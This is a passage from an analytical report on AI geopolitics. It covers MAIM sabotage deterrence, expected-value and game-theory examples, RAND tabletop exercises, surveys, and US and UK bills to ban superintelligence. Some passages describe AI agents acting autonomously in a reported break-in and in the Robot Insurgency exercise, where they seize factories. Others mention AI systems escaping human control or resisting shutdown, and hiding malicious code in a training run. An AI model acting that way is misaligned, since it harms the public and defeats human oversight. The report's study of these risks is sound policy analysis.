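Frightened states could escalate quickly. To prevent that, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, explain how they would respond, and let rivals check what is happening in their data centres. States should also avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that others panic. MAIM is stable only if each state can see the other's most advanced project and could damage it. A government would have to deliberately leave one of its most valuable assets partly exposed, which soldiers and company directors would find hard to accept.

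The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. MAD works by retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, object that AI sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor an identified attacker, because the sabotage pre-emptively stops the project. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which delayed the programme but also involved two wars in eight months.

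### Can rivals see a breakthrough coming?

A state has to know about a rival's project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, warns that governments cannot easily observe a rival's progress in AI and that a sudden jump could catch them off guard. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the last stage of development could take only days or weeks, which would be too little time for anyone to respond.

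Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this stage lasting months to years, and that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI laboratories, where security is often poor. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that China could probably follow technical work inside American projects, but sees two ways it could still be surprised. First, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right project and dismiss it. Second, even from an accurate report on a model's abilities, Chinese leaders would not learn how the model would affect the balance of power.

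Slow progress would also undermine MAIM, though less dangerously. If China can copy each American advance within months, the United States may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, so China has little reason to attack. Sabotage makes most sense when progress is fast enough to frighten the state that is behind but slow enough for that state to notice.

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a rival's progress will be hard to detect. OpenAI reportedly took a week to discover what its own agents were doing, and a foreign spy would usually know less than the developer. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right about the cause, but a plan for keeping the peace still has to cope with poor visibility. An analyst in Beijing who cannot tell whether an American laboratory is two months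 or two years from superintelligence may feel safer assuming two months.

### Where is the red line?

During the Cold War, everyone knew that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response. The closest equivalent to that trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival set a huge fleet of AIs to do this. They distinguish it from the current use of AI to assist human researchers.

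Delaney doubts that the difference is so clear. A laboratory can let its models write code, then choose experiments, then interpret results, without obviously crossing a line at any step. A government can likewise expand its data centres and training runs gradually. This objection has become stronger since 2025. Rendall and colleagues think the loop of AI improving AI may already have begun, yet no government has publicly declared that anyone has crossed a line.

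Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive, but no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know precisely what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew NATO never would.

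In both examples the forbidden act is easy to see, since people notice a blackout at once and radar operators can track a jet. But when a company lets its AI models do more of its research, even its own government may not know, so a foreign state's threat may never reach the people making that decision.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, as a last resort, a state could use a small early attack to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This would be risky because the rival might blame a failed training run on a software fault and miss the warning, or might mistake the attack for the start of a bigger one.

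### Would sabotage work?

AI projects are large targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a frontier developer needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research.

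Iran has shown that a state can attack data centres with conventional weapons. In March 2026, it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, the sites were close by, and it was striking at the American economy and its Gulf hosts, not trying to stop an AGI project. A frontier developer can keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere and move some of its work to other sites, so destroying one building might only delay it.

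Cyberattacks have a mixed record. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an enemy's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. Sabotaging a single project is easier. The Stuxnet worm reached machines that Iran had cut off from the internet, though it set the country's nuclear program back only briefly.

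A saboteur might achieve more by destroying trust in a rival's model than by destroying machines. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or just claim that it had. The US military might then hesitate to use the model for weapons or strategy, and the US would lose much of its advantage. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily such doubts arise, even about an American company's model.

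A developer that expects attacks can build hardened underground data centres or spread its training over many sites. Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive, which might give the attacker time to catch up. These defences would also make the next attack harder, much as the bombing of Osirak drove Iraq's nuclear programme underground.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic problem in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage its project. If the only penalty for racing is losing the project, the state might as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

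Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Sabotage slows that state down and makes it spend money on protection. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods may steer it towards safer ones. If it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, other states learn that it is hostile and can decide what to do next.

This explains how sabotage could buy time, but it only partly answers the RAND objection. To deter a determined state, its rivals must threaten something worse than losing the project, such as physical attacks or wider hostilities, but more effective threats are also more dangerous to carry out.

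### Would it escalate?

Delaney lists what China might do to an American AGI project, from the mildest option to the most extreme. It could launch a cyberattack or carry out untraceable sabotage, for example by paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. It could assassinate leading researchers, launch conventional missile strikes, or use tactical nuclear weapons. At the extreme, it could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across much of the United States. He thinks the most extreme options are much less likely than the mildest.

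Fear of retaliation is the main reason China would hesitate to attack an American AGI project. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war against each other, and China would have to expect a harsh response to any attack on American soil. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see a limited attack as something much larger. A missile attack would be especially easy to misread. China's known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so an American commander watching one approach could not safely assume that it carried conventional explosives and was aimed at a data centre.

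Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalating in small steps gives both sides time to negotiate before a war. They also argue that conflict is likely with or without MAIM, because a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state bidding for dominance is the one acting coercively, so sabotaging its project is self-defence.

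Most governments do not yet regard building a better model as an act of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja admit this but expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney makes a similar point but notes that hacking is already a normal part of international rivalry, while bombing another country's civilian AI projects is far outside the norm. For now, a government could hack a rival's project without having to persuade anyone that the norms had changed.

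### A worked example

The choice can be reduced to a simple calculation. A government gains on average from acting if

L × p × q > C

where L is the loss it would suffer if the rival exploited AGI, p is the chance that the rival will do so, q is the chance that the action prevents it, and C is the expected cost of acting.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival exploited AGI, and it puts the chance of that at 0.3. A military strike with a 0.4 chance of working would reduce the expected loss by 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12. If the strike also carried a 5 per cent risk of a war with a loss of 1,000, it would add an expected loss of 50. Sabotage with a 0.2 chance of working would reduce the expected loss by 6 and add only 2. On these estimates, the government would sabotage the project but not bomb it.

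Fairly small changes in belief can reverse either result:

| Action and what leaders believe | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, starting beliefs | 12 | 50 | No |
| Sabotage, starting beliefs | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Strike, but the loss is 1,000, as bad as the war itself | 120 | 50 | Yes |
| Strike, but the risk of war is 1 per cent | 12 | 10 | Yes, just |
| Sabotage, but it adds a 1 per cent risk of the same war | 6 | 12 | No |
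| Sabotage, but the chance that the rival exploits AGI is 0.05 | 1 | 2 | No |

If leaders think a rival's AGI would be as bad as losing a war, the strike has a net gain of 70, compared with 58 for sabotage. They might still try sabotage first, since they could order the strike if sabotage failed. But if they expect the rival to move its computers underground soon, waiting makes the strike less likely to work, and they may feel they have to act at once.

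The calculation leaves out a lot. Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly caused delays, so an attack that "works" may only delay the problem by three years. Leaders also disagree with one another and care about their reputations. Still, the example shows why two well-informed governments could reach opposite decisions about the same project. Nobody can measure the chance that a foreign government will exploit a technology that doesn't exist yet, and a modest change in that guess can affect the decision more than anything the intelligence agencies know about the data centre.

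### An attack to keep a monopoly

MAIM is mainly about the state that has fallen behind, but Burdette and Demelash (2025) suggest that the leader might be more dangerous. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also covers preventive military action more broadly and again concludes that war is unlikely.

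The worked example helps explain this result. A state that is behind doesn't know whether the rival's project will succeed or how much power AGI would bring. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may be able to use it to find the rival's computers and defend itself against retaliation. Suppose this raises the chance that a strike works from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the risk of war from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The strike then has an expected benefit of 24 and an expected harm of 10, so the state gains on balance by striking, even though the feared loss is the same as before.

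The leader also has less need to attack, because it can hope to stay ahead. The United States did not go to war to keep its atomic monopoly, partly because Truman expected it to last. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is therefore most worrying when the leader has a real advantage but expects to lose it soon.

### How likely is sabotage?

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument for MAIM. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three steps:

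1. China expects an American superintelligence to remove its government or end its status as a great power. He gives this a probability of about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60 per cent.
3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. But the chance that China would attack at all depends only on the first two steps, which give 42 per cent. The estimate also leaves out sabotage that causes less than six months' delay, which is probably the most common kind.

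Delaney's total is a weak basis for prediction because it multiplies one researcher's guesses and is sensitive to them. Giving each of the three steps an 80 per cent chance produces a total of 51 per cent, while more sceptical guesses of 50, 40 and 40 per cent produce 8 per cent. His reasons are more useful than the total. He thinks China has a strong strategic case for sabotage, but that its institutions may find such drastic action hard to take. He also thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

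His third step is also less certain than the logic of deterrence implies. China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. They might also decide that giving way would look weak, even if a negotiated slowdown suited both sides.

### *Superpowers and AGI*

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the same problem with China in the lead. Jacob Stokes, a China expert at CNAS who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the report. It came out on 27 August, and a week later the news coverage was mainly about military strikes, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

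Stokes's summary is much more cautious than the headlines. In it, he asks officials to rehearse how and at what point they might act against a Chinese AGI project, but he doesn't mention strikes. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels on AI, tracking progress towards AGI, and preparing to steal or copy China's technology if China develops AGI first.

Stokes includes strikes among the options he discusses. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his observation that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." He also writes that a cyberattack to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the French-language *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He wants officials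 to study it, including the targets, weapons and intelligence it would involve. That is far from recommending an attack, though governments rarely use force without first having a plan for it.

Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for restraint. He finds that AGI has moved up China's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. He also doubts that building AGI first would automatically let either country dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. In the worked example, that doubt lowers the expected loss and makes a strike harder to justify. Stealing the technology looks better by comparison, though Stokes notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets.

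Stokes's proposal drew hostile reactions in both countries. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, responded by threatening missile attacks on the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Although Hu does not speak for the Chinese government and Stokes no longer works for the American one, officials on each side could easily read such remarks as a sign of what the other side is thinking.

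### When would both sides hold back?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to examine when states would race towards AGI and when they would cooperate. It finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

A simple game between two states, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each state chooses whether to race or hold back. Each pair in the table gives the two states' results, and higher numbers are better.

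| Shared danger | Both hold back | One races (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Each racer costs both sides 1.5 | 3, 3 | 3.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |
| Each racer costs both sides 2.5 | 3, 3 | 2.5, −2.5 | −4, −4 |

If there is no shared danger, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Adding a danger of 2.5 for each racer makes holding back the better choice for each state whatever the other does, even without a treaty or a threat.

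If the shared danger from AGI is moderate, the states are in a game of chicken. Each wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back than have both race. Each therefore benefits from convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, so leaders who are somewhat afraid of AGI could talk more aggressively than leaders who aren't afraid at all. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the game with no shared danger, but it would also make sense in a game of chicken.

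States could also try to reassure each other. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. The rules for American AI models could forbid them from helping to topple foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. This might help a little, but once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could force it to keep its promise. A more believable offer is for both countries to slow down together. China would have to limit its own work too, since sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would probably provoke the United States to escalate.

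A joint slowdown needs some way to check that nobody is cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would help to secure one, because states will be reluctant to open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason. CNAS notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Inspections would require much more trust or fear than such talks.

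In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a different approach from MAIM. They want to deter AI conflict by making the American AI industry resilient, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces during the Cold War. Because those forces could survive a surprise attack, an enemy had less to gain from striking first, and the defender could wait to be sure it was under attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an opaque and heavily fortified project would cause panic.

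Which side is right depends largely on what rivals believe AGI would do to them. Suppose better protection cuts the chance that sabotage works from 0.2 to 0.05. Under the starting beliefs in the worked example, sabotage now has an expected gain of 1.5 and a cost of 2. It is no longer worthwhile, and neither is a strike, so resilience prevents an attack. But if the rival's leaders expect an American AGI to cause them a loss of 1,000, sabotage has a net gain of only 13, compared with 70 for a strike. Unless the protection also works against missiles, it mainly gives them a reason to use force instead of sabotage.

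## What do officials choose when the situation is played out in exercises?

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers ask officials to act out the decision. In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of ministers or advisers, hear about an invented crisis and argue about how to respond. Many of the exercises about AGI come from RAND, which uses its "Day After" format. RAND applied the format to nuclear proliferation before adapting it to attacks on information systems in the 1990s, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

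An AGI exercise takes two hours. In the American version, ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. An expert briefs them on events set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs and make a recommendation to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Rich Girven wrote that RAND had run the exercise 52 times, using nine scenarios, by October 2025. He described the goal as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

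An exercise can show how people reason under pressure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a wargame is valuable for how and why players decide as well as what they decide, especially when they play it only once or twice. Unlike someone answering an opinion poll, a player who wants to bomb a data centre has to defend the idea to someone playing the treasury secretary.

But the players lose nothing if they are wrong, and many of them have never held the jobs they are playing. The samples are also tiny. Even if half of all such groups would recommend a strike, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four groups did.

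The script of an exercise also helps persuade participants that AGI is a threat. Rendall and colleagues expect real policymakers, who have no experience of AGI, to dismiss the danger as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that appears harmless. People who agree to spend an afternoon on a simulated AGI crisis already take the danger more seriously than Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to.

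### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to the race that theorists describe. The players first learn from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has passed a threshold that it says represents AGI.

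The players had to judge whether to believe either claim. A large budget doesn't prove that China can meet its deadline, and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. The players often recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give American laboratories sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

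The players mostly treated the American company as a partner. This supports the view that a state would rather absorb a domestic AGI project than outlaw it, but the company in the scenario had asked the government for help. The players might have been less friendly to a company that refused to cooperate, as Anthropic did over military uses.

The players disagreed more about China. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. They were also more willing to consider measures that might make a crisis between the United States and China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

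This fits the theory of securitisation quite well, since the belief in a decisive threat made people willing to abandon normal procedure. But a "more aggressive" response could mean tighter chip controls or a crash programme at home rather than an attack.

### Robot Insurgency

In another scenario, an unknown attacker gets into driverless cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025.

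The players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response should be | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI acting on its own | Lock down networks fast to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

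The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attack would be very damaging. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

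A week later in the scenario, the government confirms that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a back channel to China, preferably set up before any crisis. In two groups, some players suggested that citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

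The players wanted a way to find out who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. But the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues drew from the discussions include nothing about prosecuting a developer or banning AGI. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. If officials think this way during a real disaster, the disaster could lead to more government funding for AI as well as new restrictions.

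These results may not show what officials would choose, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from one official in a group of twelve to a group made up entirely of officials. RAND also chose people partly for their interest in AI. The scenario described the government as considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so players who discussed those ideas were to some extent repeating what they had been given.

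### When criminals or terrorists misuse a model

Other exercises tested what officials would do about people who misuse AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest group of players, with 119 participants across ten exercises, including senior officials and specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic after an accidental release, and several states and private groups race to acquire similar weapons.

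This is the AI danger that most resembles terrorism. One of the main questions for the players was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak, including one unrelated to AI.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members, with 15 to 20 in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using an imaginary model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The difficulty was political because the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made the model.

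Acting against the company would have damaged a valuable national asset and meant admitting that oversight had failed. The players also had no reliable way to test the model, so they depended on the company's account of its risks. In the next turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

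These sessions are better evidence than Robot Insurgency of how serving officials think, because the participants were officials. They suggest that a government that invests heavily in an AI company will find it harder to treat the company as a threat later. Governments have begun to organise such exercises themselves. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

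### Intelligence Rising

In the RAND exercises, the script determines China's actions. In an older game called Intelligence Rising, other players run China and can respond. Teams represent governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". The game's facilitators ran 43 sessions, averaging about four and a half hours each, between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three of the facilitators saw, based on their answers to structured questions.

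They describe several recurring patterns:

- Theft: players routinely used cyber-espionage, and the theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events across the games.
- State control: companies usually sided with their own governments. Full nationalisation was easier for China, while American players found partnerships with companies easier.
- Force: races often ended with two national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
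- Bargaining: cooperation was hard to achieve and usually needed governments to impose it. Even when players agreed to slow down, deception was common.

This is the strongest evidence from exercises that a state would attack a rival's project. It gives less reason to think the threat of attack can prevent a race, because the players raced anyway. Teams often reached the goal at about the same time, and none won outright.

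Still, the result reflects how the game develops more than how likely a war is. Its designers built the game around a race, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. "Often" is also a facilitator's recollection of four years of games, and sessions that end in war are probably easier to remember than others. Near the end of a game, a losing team has little reason not to gamble because its players, unlike a real president, won't have to live with the consequences.

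The games made the facilitators much more worried that fear of losing the AI race could lead to war between states. The facilitators also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach far more people than exercises, but the experiments with direct questions about striking an AI project are very small. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pilot with 42 people from the site's Telegram channel. About half of them had to imagine being the US president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control the country's armed forces, and the president's national security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike.

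Of those who read the scenario, 38 per cent (about eight people) authorised the strike. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Most people refused even though the wording strongly favoured a yes, since the scenario included no dissenting adviser and ruled out better intelligence arriving in time. Those who had read the scenario gave somewhat higher chances of cooperation between the two countries, for example 19 per cent instead of 13 for a joint pause in AI development.

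A similar experiment with 40 people in the United States found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. However, 90 per cent of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20 per cent of liberals. The sample is too small for these percentages to be precise, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with more people. If the gap is real, the American response to a Chinese breakthrough could depend heavily on who is president.

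Larger surveys cover related subjects. In a Gallup poll, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 per cent did when told that another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries about military AI and measured their general willingness to use force. These results suggest how people might feel about joining an AI race, but not how they would feel about bombing a competitor.

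Americans seem less keen on using emergency powers at home. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken on 25 February 2026, the day after the defence secretary gave Anthropic his ultimatum. It found that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply and 35 per cent supported it. The government went ahead with its blacklist anyway, so public opinion may not restrain officials much, at least over a single company.

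### How much weight can the exercises bear?

Robot Insurgency players said they would need to identify an attacker quickly and would probably depend on AI companies for the expertise. More than a year later, in 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the players had found a real weakness.

The game Intelligence Rising was a less accurate guide to disputes over military contracts. American companies and leaders in the game often clashed over autonomous weapons, but they reached agreements over policy or resources. In reality, Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court.

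The exercises are therefore more useful for finding out which facts would change officials' minds than for estimating how often they would choose force. Players in different exercises wanted to know much the same things: who was responsible, whether they could believe a developer's claims, and how much a rival would gain by developing the technology first. In most of the scenarios, though, they were responding to an attack, a pandemic or criminal misuse. Two Moonshots comes closest to testing what players would do about a company that has built AGI and harmed nobody, and they were mainly interested in working with it.

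Repeating a scenario with one detail changed would give stronger evidence. Smith and colleagues suggested running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If those players were less inclined to prepare for war with China, governments would have a good reason to invest in that ability before they need it.

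## What would a ban on superintelligence do to those who defied it?

The officials and analysts who simulated AGI crises spent little time considering how to punish people who build AGI. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed prison sentences for these developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his in the House of Commons five days later. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. Neither bill had become law by early December.

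### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

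The first test describes what most people call AGI, not superintelligence. Under that wording, Greg Brockman would have come close to admitting a violation of the ban when he suggested that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government would dissolve companies that broke it, a punishment called the "corporate death penalty". The ban would be permanent, while a separate pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would also monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

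Sanders and Casar presented the legislation partly as a way to hold developers to their earlier promises, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta and OpenAI had each promised in 2025 to stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023.

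The sponsors also say that the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years is similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That is true of one nuclear offence, helping a terrorist group or a listed state sponsor of terrorism to develop such weapons, which carries up to 20 years. But the main offence, making an atomic weapon in the United States without authority, carries at least 25 years.

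In another respect the bill is stricter than the atomic weapons law, which applies to people who act knowingly. The bill would also punish recklessness, as Del Schlangen pointed out in November in the libertarian magazine Reason. The usual maximum sentence for supporting a listed terrorist group is 20 years, but a prosecutor using the bill would not have to show that an AI developer wanted to frighten anybody or knew any terrorists.

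### Would it ban the AI that people already use?

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and a system needs only one to be covered. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside their own company.

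The first trait on the list is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Another is the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can do both.

Lawyers could argue about how much speeding up counts as "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But a company that had automated the research would break the ban no matter how slowly the work went.

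Schlangen is right about the wording, though the sponsors could answer that they mean to cover current models, since they also want to pause advanced AI. An agency that removes dangerous abilities would have nothing to do unless some systems already had them. The ban on possession is harder to defend because, read literally, it would apply both to the company that trained a free model with one of the six traits and to a student who had downloaded it.

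Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. The current bill mentions the term once without defining it, so a narrower law would need a definition.

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Newsweek reported that he told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency".

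### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drew up the British bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. A bill at this stage may have only a title and a one-sentence summary, according to Parallel Parliament. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a complete draft with 42 sections, is therefore the fullest guide to what the bill's supporters want, although Sobel's final text could differ.

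| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | ControlAI's draft (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI at or above human level on a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| What else it bans | Any system with one of six precursor traits | Automating AI research; making a system materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology |
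| Penalty for people | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Penalty for companies | Dissolution | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| What happens to the system | A new agency supervises its destruction | A court orders its forfeiture and destruction, including copies, code and hardware |

ControlAI defines superintelligence by its power over the state, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but harmless to the police would not qualify. The offences cover more than building superintelligence. An engineer could get a life sentence for deliberately automating AI research, even if no superintelligence resulted. By comparison, Dario Amodei would let a company do the same after waiting 60 to 90 days.

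Much of the draft resembles counter-terrorism law. It would put the Home Secretary, the minister who bans terrorist organisations, in charge. The largest suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep registers of their customers. Every supplier would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspect funds. Good intentions would be no defence. People partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty unless they could show that they had not intended it, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

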